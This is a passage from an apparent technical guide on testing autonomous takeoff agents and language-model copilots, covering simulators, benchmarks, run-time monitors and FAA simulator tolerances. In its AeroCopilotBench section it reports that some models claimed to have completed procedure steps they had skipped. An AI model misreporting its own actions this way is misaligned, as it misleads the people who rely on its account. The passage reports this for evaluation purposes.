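A tester can use each method to check the other. When the model checker finds a violation, the tester should recreate the same sequence of events in the simulator. If the agent misbehaves there too, the fault is real. Otherwise, the model or the bench needs correcting. The model should also be able to reproduce the sequence of events in every simulator log. If it can't, it omits something that the real agent or the simulated aircraft does, and its proofs may not apply. The tester could recreate the overflow in the 2018 copilot without waiting an hour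 by setting the counter just below its limit before the takeoff begins.

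## Testing learned agents and language models

A neural network has no rules for a model checker to translate, so engineers find out what the network does mainly by running it. The tester has to know which scenarios the agent trained on, because good results on those are weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Some agents also respond differently from one run of the same scenario to the next, and any agent may behave differently after retraining.

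### Keeping test scenarios out of training

Recorded takeoffs are easy to split badly into training and test data. Suppose 100 takeoffs are recorded at ten readings a second, and a program sets aside a random tenth of the readings for testing and trains an agent on the rest. For nearly every test reading, the training data then includes a reading from a tenth of a second earlier, when the aircraft was only 0.4 knots slower, so an agent that has memorised the training data will pass. Setting aside ten whole takeoffs for testing avoids this overlap.

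The tester can hold back more than individual takeoffs:

| Held out of training | Example | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Values | An engine failure at 131 knots, after training at 130 and 132 | The agent can fill small gaps |
| Combinations | A failed left engine with wind from the left, after training on each alone | The agent can handle familiar problems together |
| Places | A runway with different markings or slope | The agent hasn't memorised a location |
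| Kinds of fault | A slow loss of thrust, after training only on sudden ones | The agent may cope with faults that nobody foresaw |

Testing agents on a kind of fault left out of training can reveal differences between them that new values of a familiar fault barely show. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained agents by trial and error to keep a small uncrewed aircraft on a curved path in wind. A takeoff test could copy the study's design, although the study includes no takeoffs or engine failures. The training mixed normal flights with flights in which one control surface was stuck from the start or became stuck at a random moment. The surface stuck at its centre, or at 25% or 50% of its full movement in either direction.

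The researchers then flew two sets of 1,000 test flights. The first set added stuck positions between those used in training. In the second, the faulty surface moved erratically for one to ten seconds, which had never happened in training.

They compared three designs. In the standard one, a network received a description of the fault along with its other readings. In the other two, a second network used that description to adjust the main network's internal calculations. FiLM rescales and shifts signals inside the main network, while LoRA adds a compact correction to its weights. The errors below are distances from the path when the rudder was faulty.

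| Agent | Stuck rudder, average peak error | Stuck rudder, worst error | Erratic rudder, average peak error | Erratic rudder, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 11.6 m | 36.8 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| FiLM | 9.6 m | 21.3 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| LoRA | 9.7 m | 21.6 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

The average peak errors were within about 2 m of one another with a stuck rudder, but with an erratic rudder the standard network's average peak error was about four times as large as the others'. Testing only new stuck positions would have given little warning of this difference.

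The standard network also handled faulty ailerons better than a faulty rudder. Marquis and Farhood suggest this was partly because aileron faults came up twice as often in training. Takeoff training can easily be more unbalanced than that. If engine failures are spread evenly over the takeoff run, the agent will train on very few close to V1, where the decision is hardest.

All the agents in this study received an exact description of the fault. During a takeoff, an agent usually has to work out from its readings that an engine has failed. A test that tells the agent about the fault leaves out that part of the task, unless the real aircraft has a separate system that also tells it.

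### Retesting after every change

A small change to a learned agent can have a large effect. Marquis and Farhood varied the size of the LoRA correction and tested the agent with an erratic rudder. The average peak error was about 20 m at sizes of 32 and 64, but at 48 the peak error exceeded 150 m, which nobody would have predicted from the other two results. On the taxiway, Fremont's team likewise made TaxiNet worse by training it further on the place where it had failed.

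After retraining, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, with the same random seeds, and count the results that changed. Suppose the old agent failed 12 of 300 takeoffs and the new one fails 8. The new agent might have passed 10 takeoffs that the old one failed, and failed 6 that the old one passed. If the two versions were equally good overall, at least 10 of the 16 changed results would favour the new one about 23% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weak, and the 6 new failures need investigating.

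Choosing the best of many trained agents also inflates its score. Suppose developers train 20 networks, each of which would pass 95% of all possible scenarios, and test them on 300 of those scenarios. By luck alone, the best will probably pass about 97%. The developers should choose the winner on one set of scenarios and measure it on another.

The test record should identify the exact version of the agent. For a network, that means the file of trained weights. For a language model, it includes the model version, instructions, tools and settings, since changing any of them can change the response to an engine failure. A model that the airline reaches over the internet is harder to identify, because its provider may replace it without the airline's involvement.

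### An airliner autopilot trained on one flight

*Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) describes the Intelligent Autopilot System, which learned by imitating a human pilot. An Oman Air captain with more than 9,000 flying hours flew a simulated Boeing 787 from London Heathrow to Birmingham in X-Plane. The system recorded his control movements and the flight data, and the new networks were trained on that single flight.

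The system contains 22 small neural networks, each for one task. During takeoff, for example, one network receives the difference between the current and desired nose angles and returns how fast the nose should move. A second turns that rate into an elevator command. A program with fixed rules, the Flight Manager, tracks the speed, height and distance to the next waypoint, and selects which networks are active. X-Plane and the system exchange data every 0.1 seconds.

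In the takeoff test, the system had to hold the nose at 15 degrees after the takeoff run. The text gives the number of takeoffs as 10, but a figure caption gives it as 15, which better fits the number of recorded readings.

| | System | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoffs | 10 or 15 | 1 |
| Average nose angle | 15.24° | 15.17° |
| Standard deviation of the readings | 0.6° | 0.07° |

A statistical test showed that the two averages were equivalent, meaning that they differed by less than 0.8 degrees. But an average can hide inconsistent flying, since an agent that held 10 degrees on half its takeoffs and 20 on the rest would also average 15. This system was not that inconsistent, but its readings varied about eight times as much as the captain's. The test also treated successive readings from the same takeoff as independent, which overstates how much evidence a few flights provide.

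The most impressive results are for landings. In a 50-knot crosswind with gusts of up to 70 knots, the system stayed lined up with the runway in all ten approaches, whereas an earlier version did so in four. The aircraft's standard autopilot disconnected every time. Even with no failures in ten approaches, the 95% upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is 26%.

None of the 2021 experiments involved an engine failure, a fire or a rejected takeoff. For emergencies, Baomar and Bentley refer to their 2016 and 2017 papers, which describe earlier versions that learned from demonstrations by Baomar, who is not a pilot. The 2021 version has redesigned networks, including a new one for the throttle, so even perfect results from the old version in rejected takeoffs would not show that the new version can perform them.

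The takeoff test also gives little reason to expect the networks to handle an engine failure. The network that controls the nose receives only the error in nose angle, not airspeed or engine readings. After an engine failure, 15 degrees is usually too steep for a twin-engine airliner to hold V2. Unless another part of the system lowered the target, these networks would keep the nose at 15 degrees while the speed fell.

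The captain rated the system's flying as "intermediate" and said it needed training on more conditions and malfunctions. He had supplied the demonstration and co-founded the company that provided the training, so he was not an independent judge.

### Whether small networks are easier to verify

Baomar and Bentley argue that engineers can test and verify many small networks more easily than one large one. This is true of each small network on its own. The nose-angle network, for example, has one input, so a program can test it on every error from −30 to +30 degrees, in steps of 0.01, with only 6,001 calculations.

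The program can also bound the output between the tested values. It multiplies the maximum amplification of each layer's weights to get an upper limit on how steeply the output can change. Marquis and Farhood used this calculation to compare the sensitivity of their networks. If the limit is 4 units per degree, every output between tested values is within 0.02 units of the output at the nearest tested value, which is at most 0.005 degrees away.

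Such a check covers only a single network. In flight, one network's output becomes the next one's input, and the aircraft's delayed response feeds back as a new reading, so the whole loop can overshoot even if each network is correct. Separate networks help an engineer find the faulty part, but only a closed-loop test shows how the parts work together. The Flight Manager follows rules, so a model checker could examine it the same way as the Soar copilot.

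In Baomar and Bentley's tests, the aircraft oscillated when holding a height or a climb rate. This counts against their stronger claim, that their training data contain patterns that "guarantee the elimination of unexpected behaviour". They traced the oscillation to the only network that handled two tasks, and suggested splitting it. Their modular design made the likely cause easier to find, but they discovered the oscillation itself by flying the system.

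Their rule for ending training cannot support a guarantee either. Training continued until the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's output and the pilot's action, fell below 0.01. The outputs range from −1 to 1. A network could command full left instead of full right in two of 1,000 examples, match the other 998 exactly, and still have a mean squared error of only

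2 × 2² / 1,000 = 0.008

If those two examples came from the second after an engine failure, the network would pass this check and steer off the runway.

### Language models as copilots

A language model can carry out a procedure without any training flights, because its training data may include the aircraft's handbook. AeroCopilotBench measures how well models do this. Yuan and colleagues gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks with 259 safety rules and ran each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The models received no emergency checklist, so they had to rely on knowledge from their training data.

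The model acted as pilot monitoring. It could read instruments and set switches and levers, but the pilot flying kept continuous control of the aircraft. Yuan and colleagues cite studies in which language models predicted flight paths less accurately during rapidly changing phases of flight, and took longer than conventional prediction models. Takeoff is one of those phases, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a model could steer the aircraft.

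Two groups of tasks concern takeoff. The first has eleven tasks on engine failure during takeoff in the twin-engine Piper, including both abandoned and continued takeoffs. The second has two tasks on engine failure just after takeoff in the single-engine Cessna. The run counts below are calculated from the published success rates of seven of the models.

| Model | Success on all tasks | Tasks passed in all three runs | Failure during takeoff, Piper | Failure just after takeoff, Cessna |
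|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 24 of 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 27 of 33 | 1 of 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 22 of 33 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 19 of 33 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 8 of 33 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 1 of 33 | 0 of 6 |

Across all 12 models, 44% of the Piper runs and 24% of the Cessna runs succeeded. The model with the best overall score failed four of its six Cessna runs, so an overall score does not reliably predict performance in any one emergency. Six runs are too few to rank the models on the Cessna procedure.

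These takeoffs lack the time pressure of a real one because the simulated cockpit pauses while the model responds. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.4 turns per run, which would take about 27 seconds at two seconds per turn. The jet in the earlier examples accelerates from 80 knots to V1 in only 14 seconds. A tester who wants to use such a model during takeoff has to repeat the tasks in a simulator that keeps running while the model responds.

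In most failed runs (1,068 of 1,604), the model achieved every critical goal but left other items in the procedure undone. In some runs, a model listed a step but never carried it out, or claimed to have completed a step it had skipped. The scoring program should therefore read the control log and ignore the model's own account.

Aviation knowledge was also a poor predictor of success in the cockpit. Six of the models took a test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. They scored between 74% and 89%, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. One model had about the same knowledge score as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but less than half its success rate.

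These tasks are hard to keep out of training data because the handbooks are published, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them. A tester can check for memorised answers by changing the published procedure, for instance by swapping two steps, and giving the model the new version as the airline's manual. A model that still follows the published order is relying on memory, which would be dangerous at any airline whose procedures differ from the manufacturer's.

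### Repeating the same takeoff

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 159 of 219 runs (72.6%) but passed all three runs on only 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%). The second rate would have been about 38% (0.726³) if every task had been equally hard and every run independent, and 72.6% if each task had always given the same result. The actual rate lies between the two, so some failures came from hard tasks and others from variation between runs.

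Across the 12 models, 31% of the model and task pairs had both a success and a failure. The simulated cockpit responds identically to identical commands, so all of this variation came from the models. When a model skipped a required step, it had often performed that step in another run of the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so for 22 of its 25 omissions, so it could evidently perform those steps, but not reliably.

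Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four models and found that several models gave the same wrong reason for departing from the handbook. During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four closed a cooling flap on the burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook requires the flap to be open. A second language model is a weak safeguard against such an error, because it may agree with the first.

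Three runs are enough to show that a model is unreliable. Three runs of one scenario without a failure don't show that it is reliable, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that scenario is still 63%.

| Failure rate in one scenario | Chance that three runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 5 |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

The tester can save time by repeating the critical scenarios more often than the others. In the 300-run plan, the engine trouble occurs within 2 knots of V1 in 60 runs. Running those 60 scenarios 30 times each and the other 240 three times each takes 2,520 runs, or 63 hours in real time. Simulating faster than real time may not help if the model takes seconds to respond.

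Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. Yuan and colleagues used a low value of 0.2, and the results still varied. Setting it to zero usually reduces the variation further, but the tester might get the same lucky answer 30 times. Some repeats should therefore change details that don't matter, such as the order of the engine readings or the wording of the captain's request. If these changes alter the decision, the agent is unreliable, even if it answers consistently for each wording or order.

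### Run-time assurance

If testing doesn't give engineers enough trust in a learned agent, they can limit the damage it does. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the agent's commands and the aircraft's state during takeoff. If the agent is about to break a safety limit, the monitor blocks the command or passes control to a backup controller. The monitor and the backup follow explicit rules, so engineers can apply model checking to them even when they can't apply it to the agent.

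Blocking forbidden commands would have prevented very few of the failures in AeroCopilotBench, because in nearly all of them the model had left something undone. A monitor for a copilot also needs deadlines, so it can prompt the captain when a required callout or action is missing.

A flying agent is harder to monitor during takeoff than in cruise because the safe response reverses at V1. The table applies to the jet in the earlier examples.

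| Part of the takeoff | The monitor steps in if | The backup's task |
|---|---|---|
| Before V1 | The agent hasn't begun a required stop by the last safe moment, or is about to leave the pavement | Stop |
| From V1 to liftoff | The agent tries to stop although the aircraft can fly, or is about to leave the pavement | Continue, steer and raise the nose at VR |
| Initial climb | The speed approaches the 143-knot safety limit | Lower the nose and regain V2 |

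The monitor's last safe moment to force a stop before V1 depends on how quickly the aircraft is gaining speed. Suppose the monitor and backup together need 0.3 seconds. After a fire warning with full thrust, the monitor has to act by 134.8 knots, as in the earlier delay example. After a complete engine failure below VEF, the aircraft gains speed more slowly, and the monitor can wait until 135.6 knots. The monitor shouldn't force a stop for a failure between VEF and V1.

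The monitor has to sit between the agent and the controls so that, after V1, it can reject a wrong command before it reaches the engines. If the agent closes the throttles at 137 knots and the monitor reopens them a second later, the engines may need several seconds to recover full thrust. Meanwhile, the aircraft would lose speed and use up runway.

For steering, a fixed limit on distance from the centreline is a poor trigger, because it ignores how fast the aircraft is drifting. Let *y* be the current deviation, *u* the sideways speed away from the centreline, *d* the delay before the backup takes effect and *b* the rate at which the backup can reduce the sideways speed. The greatest deviation will be

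*y* + *u* × *d* + *u*² / (2*b*)

On the 45 m runway from the earlier example, a wheel leaves the pavement when the aircraft is 18.5 m from the centreline. At 70 m/s, an aircraft pointing 3 degrees off the runway heading drifts sideways at about 3.7 m/s. If *d* is 0.3 seconds and *b* is 1.5 m/s², it will drift another 5.6 m, so the backup has to take over before the deviation reaches 12.9 m. If an engine failure uses up half the steering force and *b* falls to 0.75 m/s², the limit falls to about 8.5 m. If the aircraft were pointing 6 degrees off with both engines running, it would drift about 20 m and leave the pavement even if it started on the centreline.

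### Testing the switch during the takeoff run

Handing control from the agent to a backup controller can itself make the aircraft swerve. Suppose an engine has failed and the agent is using a large rudder deflection to keep the aircraft perfectly straight. If the backup is the test bench's reference controller, it receives zero deviation and zero heading error, so it centres the rudder and the aircraft swings towards the failed engine. A backup that starts from the rudder's current position and adjusts it gradually avoids this sudden change, but that position may be wrong if the agent is faulty. This kind of backup needs to be tested taking over from both working and faulty agents.

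To measure the effect of switching alone, the tester can force a switch while the agent is flying correctly. The first run might switch at 60 knots, and each run after it half a second later, until VR. For the example aircraft in a normal takeoff, this takes about 40 runs. A second series with an engine already failed will expose the rudder problem. The tester compares each run with the same takeoff flown without a switch, so any extra deviation comes from the change of control.

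The next tests replace the agent with deliberately bad ones:

| Test agent | Moment of the error | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the throttles without reason | 0.5 knots below V1 | The aircraft stops on the runway |
| Closes the throttles without reason | 0.5 knots above V1 | The monitor blocks the command and the takeoff continues |
| Stops sending commands | At an engine failure at 120 knots | The backup begins the stop before V1 |
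| Applies full left rudder | 60, 108, 112, 135 and 140 knots | The wheels stay on the pavement |
| Alternates between full left and full right rudder | From 100 knots | The backup takes over once and keeps control |
| Flies correctly | Normal and engine-out takeoffs in strong crosswinds | The monitor never steps in |

The alternating agent checks that control doesn't pass back and forth. Noise can cause a similar problem at V1. If the airspeed reading fluctuates by 1 knot either way, it may cross V1 several times in half a second, and the monitor could alternate between permitting and forbidding a stop. Once the monitor detects that the aircraft has passed V1, it should treat V1 as passed for the rest of the takeoff.

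The monitor also needs tests with faulty sensors. If it uses the same airspeed reading as the agent and that reading sticks at 110 knots, it will permit a stop when the true airspeed is 138 knots. A second airspeed sensor would help, but the tester still has to check what the monitor does when the two sensors disagree and it can't determine which is right.

Finally, the tester can estimate how often the complete system would fail. Suppose the agent needs rescuing in one takeoff in 200, and the backup fails in one rescue in 50. Suppose also that the monitor takes over needlessly in one takeoff in 100, and the backup then fails once in 1,000. The overall failure rate is

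1/200 × 1/50 + 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1.1 in 10,000

If a rough switch instead makes the backup fail in one needless takeover in 50, the overall failure rate rises to 3 in 10,000, and needless takeovers cause two thirds of the failures. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the aircraft less safe by triggering more needless takeovers.

The tester must measure the backup's failure rate during rescues in situations where the agent goes wrong. A learned agent may fail mostly on wet runways in crosswinds, where the tires also have the least grip for the backup to use. The tester should collect the agent's failures from earlier tests, replay each one up to the moment when the monitor would step in, and let the backup fly from there.

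## How far simulator results apply to a real aircraft

Results about an agent's decisions usually apply to a real aircraft better than results about the aircraft's path, provided that the agent receives realistic readings at realistic times. An agent that closes the throttles because an engine has failed 10 knots above V1 has made the wrong decision, however well the tyres grip. Whether an aircraft that correctly stops from V1 stays on the runway depends on braking, thrust and wind, and the simulator can model any of these inaccurately. A backup controller that rescues every simulated takeoff may therefore still fail in an aircraft whose tyres grip less than the simulated ones.

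### Uneven thrust and how fast it decays

After an engine failure, the moment that turns the nose is the working engine's thrust multiplied by its distance from the centreline, so an engine that produces 100 kN at 5.5 m gives 550 kN·m. Both numbers are easy to measure, but it is harder to establish how fast the failed engine loses its thrust.

Suppose the full imbalance turns the nose at 6 degrees per second squared, and the agent needs one second to apply rudder. If the thrust vanishes at once, the nose swings by

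½ × 6 × 1² = 3 degrees

If the thrust falls steadily to zero over that second, the swing is only

6 × 1³ / 6 = 1 degree

At 70 m/s, an aircraft on these headings moves sideways at 3.7 and 1.2 m/s. The tyres and tail fin would reduce both swings, but an agent that has experienced only the gentler failure has had to correct about a third as much.

Flight records may not include engines that stop completely. NASA's *Flight Test Safety Database*, which lists hazards and precautions for test teams, limits the first engine cuts to idle. An idling engine is still running, unlike one that has broken apart or lost its fuel.

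### Tyre grip and stopping distance

If the real tyres grip less than the simulated ones, the aircraft slows down less quickly under braking and needs more runway to stop. The next table shows this effect for the earlier worked example, a stop from 136 knots on a 2,300 m runway.

| Real braking compared with simulated | Total distance | Result on the real runway |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2,182 m | Stops with 118 m left |
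| 5% weaker | 2,225 m | Stops with 75 m left |
| 10% weaker | 2,272 m | Stops with 28 m left |
| 15% weaker | 2,326 m | Leaves the end at 22 knots |
| 20% weaker | 2,386 m | Leaves the end at 39 knots |

An error of about 13% is enough to turn a safe stop into an overrun. The table's figures assume that tyre grip supplies all the braking. Air drag supplies part of it in a real stop, so a 10% error in grip alone would add somewhat less than the 91 m shown.

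The same percentage error in braking adds more stopping distance on a wet runway. If braking falls from 3 to 1.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 1,633 m, and a further 10% loss adds 181 m. Wet grip is also harder to predict, because it changes with speed, water depth, tyre wear and surface texture. A scenario file that describes the runway only as "wet" leaves out most of this variation.

A tyre uses the same grip for braking and steering. In a common simplified model, a tyre that uses 90% of its grip to brake has √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, left to resist sideways movement. A simulator can be accurate when the aircraft only brakes or only steers, yet be wrong when the aircraft does both at once, as it must after an engine failure just before V1 on a wet runway in a crosswind.

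### Ground effect

A wing produces more lift and less drag close to the ground than it does higher up. During an engine-out takeoff, the aircraft may therefore lift off and then have difficulty climbing. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator built around this effect and calculates how much thrust small aircraft need for level flight at different heights. At a quarter of a wingspan above the ground, a prototype designed to fly in ground effect needed 25% less thrust than in free air, and a radio-controlled aircraft needed 17% less. At one full wingspan, the reduction was below 3% for both.

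These are simulated figures for very light aircraft, so a tester can't apply them directly to an airliner. But even a modest drag error can matter to an airliner with one engine out. If its drag is a tenth of its weight and its climb gradient is 2.4%, 10% more drag reduces the gradient to 1.4%.

El Hariry and colleagues also compared their simulator with JSBSim, starting both from the same conditions and leaving the controls alone. The two produced nearly identical flights with ground effect switched off. When ground effect was switched on in their own simulator, at a height of 1 m, the correlation in airspeed fell to 0.948 because JSBSim was running without it. They list ground effect as partial or optional in JSBSim, so a tester should check that the aircraft model includes it.

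Correlation is a poor measure of whether a simulator is accurate enough. In the same comparison, the correlation in altitude was still 0.9999 although only one simulator included ground effect. If a simulated aircraft always flew 10 knots too fast, its airspeed would still correlate perfectly with the real aircraft's. The tester needs the size of the error at each moment, in knots or feet.

### Sensor noise and delay

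El Hariry and colleagues tested how a learned controller coped with imperfect readings while it followed commanded bank angles. Random sensor noise made almost no difference. Delay did much more damage on one of their two aircraft:

| Condition | Average bank error, ground-effect prototype | Average bank error, radio-controlled aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 2.0° | 1.3° |
| Longest delay in readings (80 ms) | 20.6° | 9.7° |
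| Longest delay in commands (100 ms) | 21.7° | 11.7° |

(The averages are root-mean-square errors, which give large errors extra weight.)

The radio-controlled aircraft lost no accuracy at the shorter delays, while the prototype got worse even at the shortest, so a delay that one aircraft tolerates can degrade the control of another. None of these flights was a takeoff, but an agent steering an aircraft down a runway also relies on a fast control loop, and delay could affect it in the same way.

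A controller can average out random noise, but not an airspeed reading that is 2 knots low throughout the run. The agent would detect V1 only when the aircraft was already 2 knots above it. To reproduce such errors, the bench needs measurements from the real sensors at takeoff speeds and nose angles.

### Comparing the simulator with flight records

To validate a simulator, engineers reproduce a recorded flight and measure the differences:

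1. They choose a flight with a complete record of control positions, speed, height, heading and engine readings.
2. They give the simulated aircraft the same weight, balance, flaps, wind and temperature.
3. They move the simulated controls as the pilot moved the real ones, and fail the engine at the same speed.
4. They plot the simulated and real values together and check that every difference stays within a stated tolerance.

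The third step, replaying the recorded controls, is important because it reveals errors in the aircraft model that a good controller would otherwise mask. For example, if the simulated aircraft swings too little, an agent will use less rudder, and both the simulated and real aircraft will stay near the centreline.

The US tolerances for training simulators are in Part 60 of Title 14. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) gives most of those that apply to takeoff:

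| Test | How closely the simulator has to match |
|---|---|
| Engine failure at VMCG | Largest sideways deviation within 25% or 5 feet; failure speed within 1 knot |
| Engine failure on takeoff | Airspeed and failure speed within 3 knots, height within 20 feet, pitch and angle of attack within 1.5°, roll and sideslip within 2°, heading within 3° |
| Rejected takeoff | Time within 5% or 1.5 seconds; distance within 7.5% or 250 feet |
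| Engine failure after takeoff, with hands off the controls | Rotation rates within 20% or 2° per second |
| Initial climb on one engine | Airspeed within 3 knots; climb rate within 5% or 100 feet per minute |
| Stop on a wet runway | Distance within 10% or 200 feet |
| Engine slowing from takeoff power to idle | Response times within 10% or 0.25 seconds |

(Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and sideslip is the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through it.)

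The FAA grades full flight simulators from A to D, with D the highest, and requires the hands-off and wet-runway tests only for levels C and D. The hands-off test is especially useful for judging a simulator used to test an agent. Nobody touches the controls from five seconds before the failure until five seconds after it, or until the aircraft has rolled 30 degrees, so a pilot's corrections can't hide an error in the simulator's model.

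EASA publishes its own standards for aeroplane training simulators, called CS-FSTD(A). These share a common origin with the American requirements, which an earlier FAA rule aligned with international standards documents. A European tester should still take each tolerance from the EASA text.

### What the tolerances mean for an agent's score

A simulator can meet all these tolerances and still be too inaccurate to settle a close result. The earlier engine-out trace had several narrow margins:

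| Result in the trace | Margin | Permitted simulator error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 feet at the runway end, with a limit of 35 | 5 feet | 20 feet |
| Lowest climb speed of 145 knots, with a safety limit of 143 | 2 knots | 3 knots |
| Climb gradient of 2.8%, with a limit of 2.4% | About 60 feet per minute | 100 feet per minute |
| Deviation of 22 feet, with a limit of 30 | 8 feet | 25% or 5 feet |

Of the four passes, only the deviation has a margin larger than the permitted error. If the simulated drift were 25% too small, the real aircraft would drift about 29 feet and stay just inside the limit. The other three passes could be failures in the real aircraft. The simulator might also err in the opposite direction and penalise a good agent.

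The rejected-takeoff tolerance has a similar effect on the worked example. If the simulated aircraft stops in 2,182 m and that is 7.5% less than the real distance, the real aircraft needs 2,359 m and overruns the runway by 59 m. If the simulator's error were within the 250-foot limit instead, the real aircraft would need at most 2,258 m and would stay on the runway.

Some of the validation tests are also milder than the scenarios an agent faces. The rejected takeoff may begin at 80% of V1, which is 109 knots in the example. The brakes must absorb about 56% more energy to stop from the full V1 of 136 knots, and they can lose force when very hot. The FAA asks for the main engine-failure test near maximum takeoff weight, but a light aircraft with V1 close to VMCG is harder to keep straight. In the crosswind test, at speeds below 40 knots, the simulator only has to show the correct trend in rudder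 and heading.

Ground effect has its own test, with tolerances that include 3 knots of airspeed and 5 feet or 10% of height. In the FAA text, that test takes place during landing, so it does not directly check an engine-out liftoff.

For wet runways, the FAA accepts engineering data derived from a dry-runway stop and the estimated effect of water on braking. A simulator can therefore qualify without being compared with a real wet stop. The reason is safety. To protect the test crew, the precautions in NASA's database for takeoff tests with engine cuts include a dry, hard runway, daylight, and a wind of no more than 5 knots with no tailwind. As a result, the best flight data come from the easiest conditions.

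A tester can find out which results depend on the simulator's accuracy by varying the model's values within their likely error. For example, the 300-run plan could use two values each for tyre grip, thrust decay, drag and sensor delay, which gives 16 versions of the aircraft. The resulting 4,800 takeoffs take 120 hours in real time, or 2.4 hours at 50 times real time. An agent that stops safely in all 16 versions doesn't depend on any one of those values being exactly right. If an agent overruns the runway whenever grip is 10% lower, the tester needs better braking data before accepting the result. Agents trained on varied models also need to be tested with values outside the training range.

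### What "FAA-approved" X-Plane means

Flight schools and simulator makers sometimes describe X-Plane as "FAA-approved". This can mean that the FAA has approved a training device that combines X-Plane with particular controls, displays and other hardware, so a student can count some time in the device towards a licence or rating. The approval doesn't cover X-Plane on an ordinary computer, every aircraft model made for it, or an agent that flies in it.

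Under the eCFR rules, qualification applies to a particular training device and its sponsor, the organisation responsible for it. The FAA expects the sponsor to use a specific full flight simulator at least once every 12 months in an approved training programme for the aircraft it represents. Many smaller devices that run X-Plane are "aviation training devices", which the FAA approves under a separate system.

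According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), a rule change in 1980 allowed airlines to use simulators qualified at the highest grades for up to 100% of required pilot training, testing and checking. That training and testing is for people learning to fly an aircraft whose design a regulator has already approved, so the rule doesn't establish that a simulator is accurate enough to be used for approving a new controller.

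Users also cannot see X-Plane's equations, so El Hariry and colleagues could not compare its model with theirs term by term. Instead, they ran their controller in X-Plane and treated stable flight there as qualitative evidence of robustness. This is a sensible check, because an agent that works in only one simulator has probably come to depend on a peculiarity of that simulator. An agent that passes could still fail in the real aircraft.

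### Simulation as certification evidence

Manufacturers normally show how an airliner performs and handles by flying it. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) sets out methods for these flight tests. But regulators accept simulation for some questions that flight tests alone could not answer.

Automatic landing is the best-known precedent for relying on simulation. Regulators want dangerous touchdowns to be very rare. For example, the usual target for touchdowns less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway is about one in a million landings. No manufacturer could demonstrate this with real landings, so engineers use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw the wind, turbulence, weight, balance and guidance-signal errors at random from stated distributions, simulate many landings, and use a smaller number of real landings to check the simulator.

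The method works well because touchdown distance varies continuously. Suppose the simulated aircraft touches down 440 m beyond the start of the runway on average, with a standard deviation of 80 m. The 60 m limit is then 4.75 standard deviations below the average. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about one landing in a million falls short of the limit, and the engineers can estimate this rate from a few thousand runs. They still have to justify assuming that the distribution is normal at its extreme end, where they have little data.

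The same method can be applied to guidance for low-visibility takeoff, because distance from the centreline is also continuous. The choice between stopping and continuing is binary, so a thousand correct decisions give engineers no curve to extend to estimate how often the agent will make a wrong one. The automatic-landing precedent is therefore more direct support for simulating an agent's steering than for simulating its decisions, even though the steering depends more on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

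For training simulators that reproduce a full stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift, the FAA also accepts data from a manufacturer's engineering simulator in place of flight records where flight tests would be dangerous. Beyond the stall, the training simulator has to show correct trends but no longer has to meet numerical tolerances.

The European research project Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS) also developed guidelines for replacing some helicopter certification flights with simulation. Replacing engine-out takeoffs this way requires good flight records to check the simulation against. An FAA rule helps by requiring manufacturers to record engine-out rejected takeoffs during certification tests, for use in helicopter simulators.

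### What flight tests have added

Airbus tested automatic takeoff on a large airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which ended in 2020. It reported more than 500 flights, of which about 450 collected video for the image-recognition software and six tested the autonomous functions, with five takeoffs and landings each. Those 30 takeoffs can show that the system works in a real aircraft, but even if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. The 450 video flights also suggest how much real imagery a camera-based agent may need.

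The light-aircraft maker Pipistrel and the flight-control company Amazilia Aerospace used a crewed aircraft to prepare for an uncrewed one. They added computers and actuators to a two-seat aircraft with a 100-horsepower engine, according to a talk by their engineers published by the Flight Test Safety Committee. A safety pilot sat on the left and a flight-test engineer on the right. Pressing a button disconnected the automatic system within about 50 to 100 milliseconds and returned the aircraft to its ordinary mechanical controls. If the button failed, the crew could cut the system's power or overpower the actuators.

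The software went through ordinary simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests before it flew. On the aircraft, the team first tested individual actuators, then autopilot functions, then automatic throttle, taxiing and braking, and finally takeoff and landing. By the time of the talk, the aircraft had made 23 automatic takeoffs and 65 automatic landings. In one takeoff the engineers showed, it strayed 1.5 m from the centreline.

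Work on the automatic throttle may have taken up most of the flight time. The engineers blamed nonlinearities in the control chain, which meant that equal throttle movements did not always produce equal changes in thrust. The simulations had evidently not removed this problem before the first flight. This matters for engine-out takeoff tests because the agent's steering and climb both depend on how the working engine responds.

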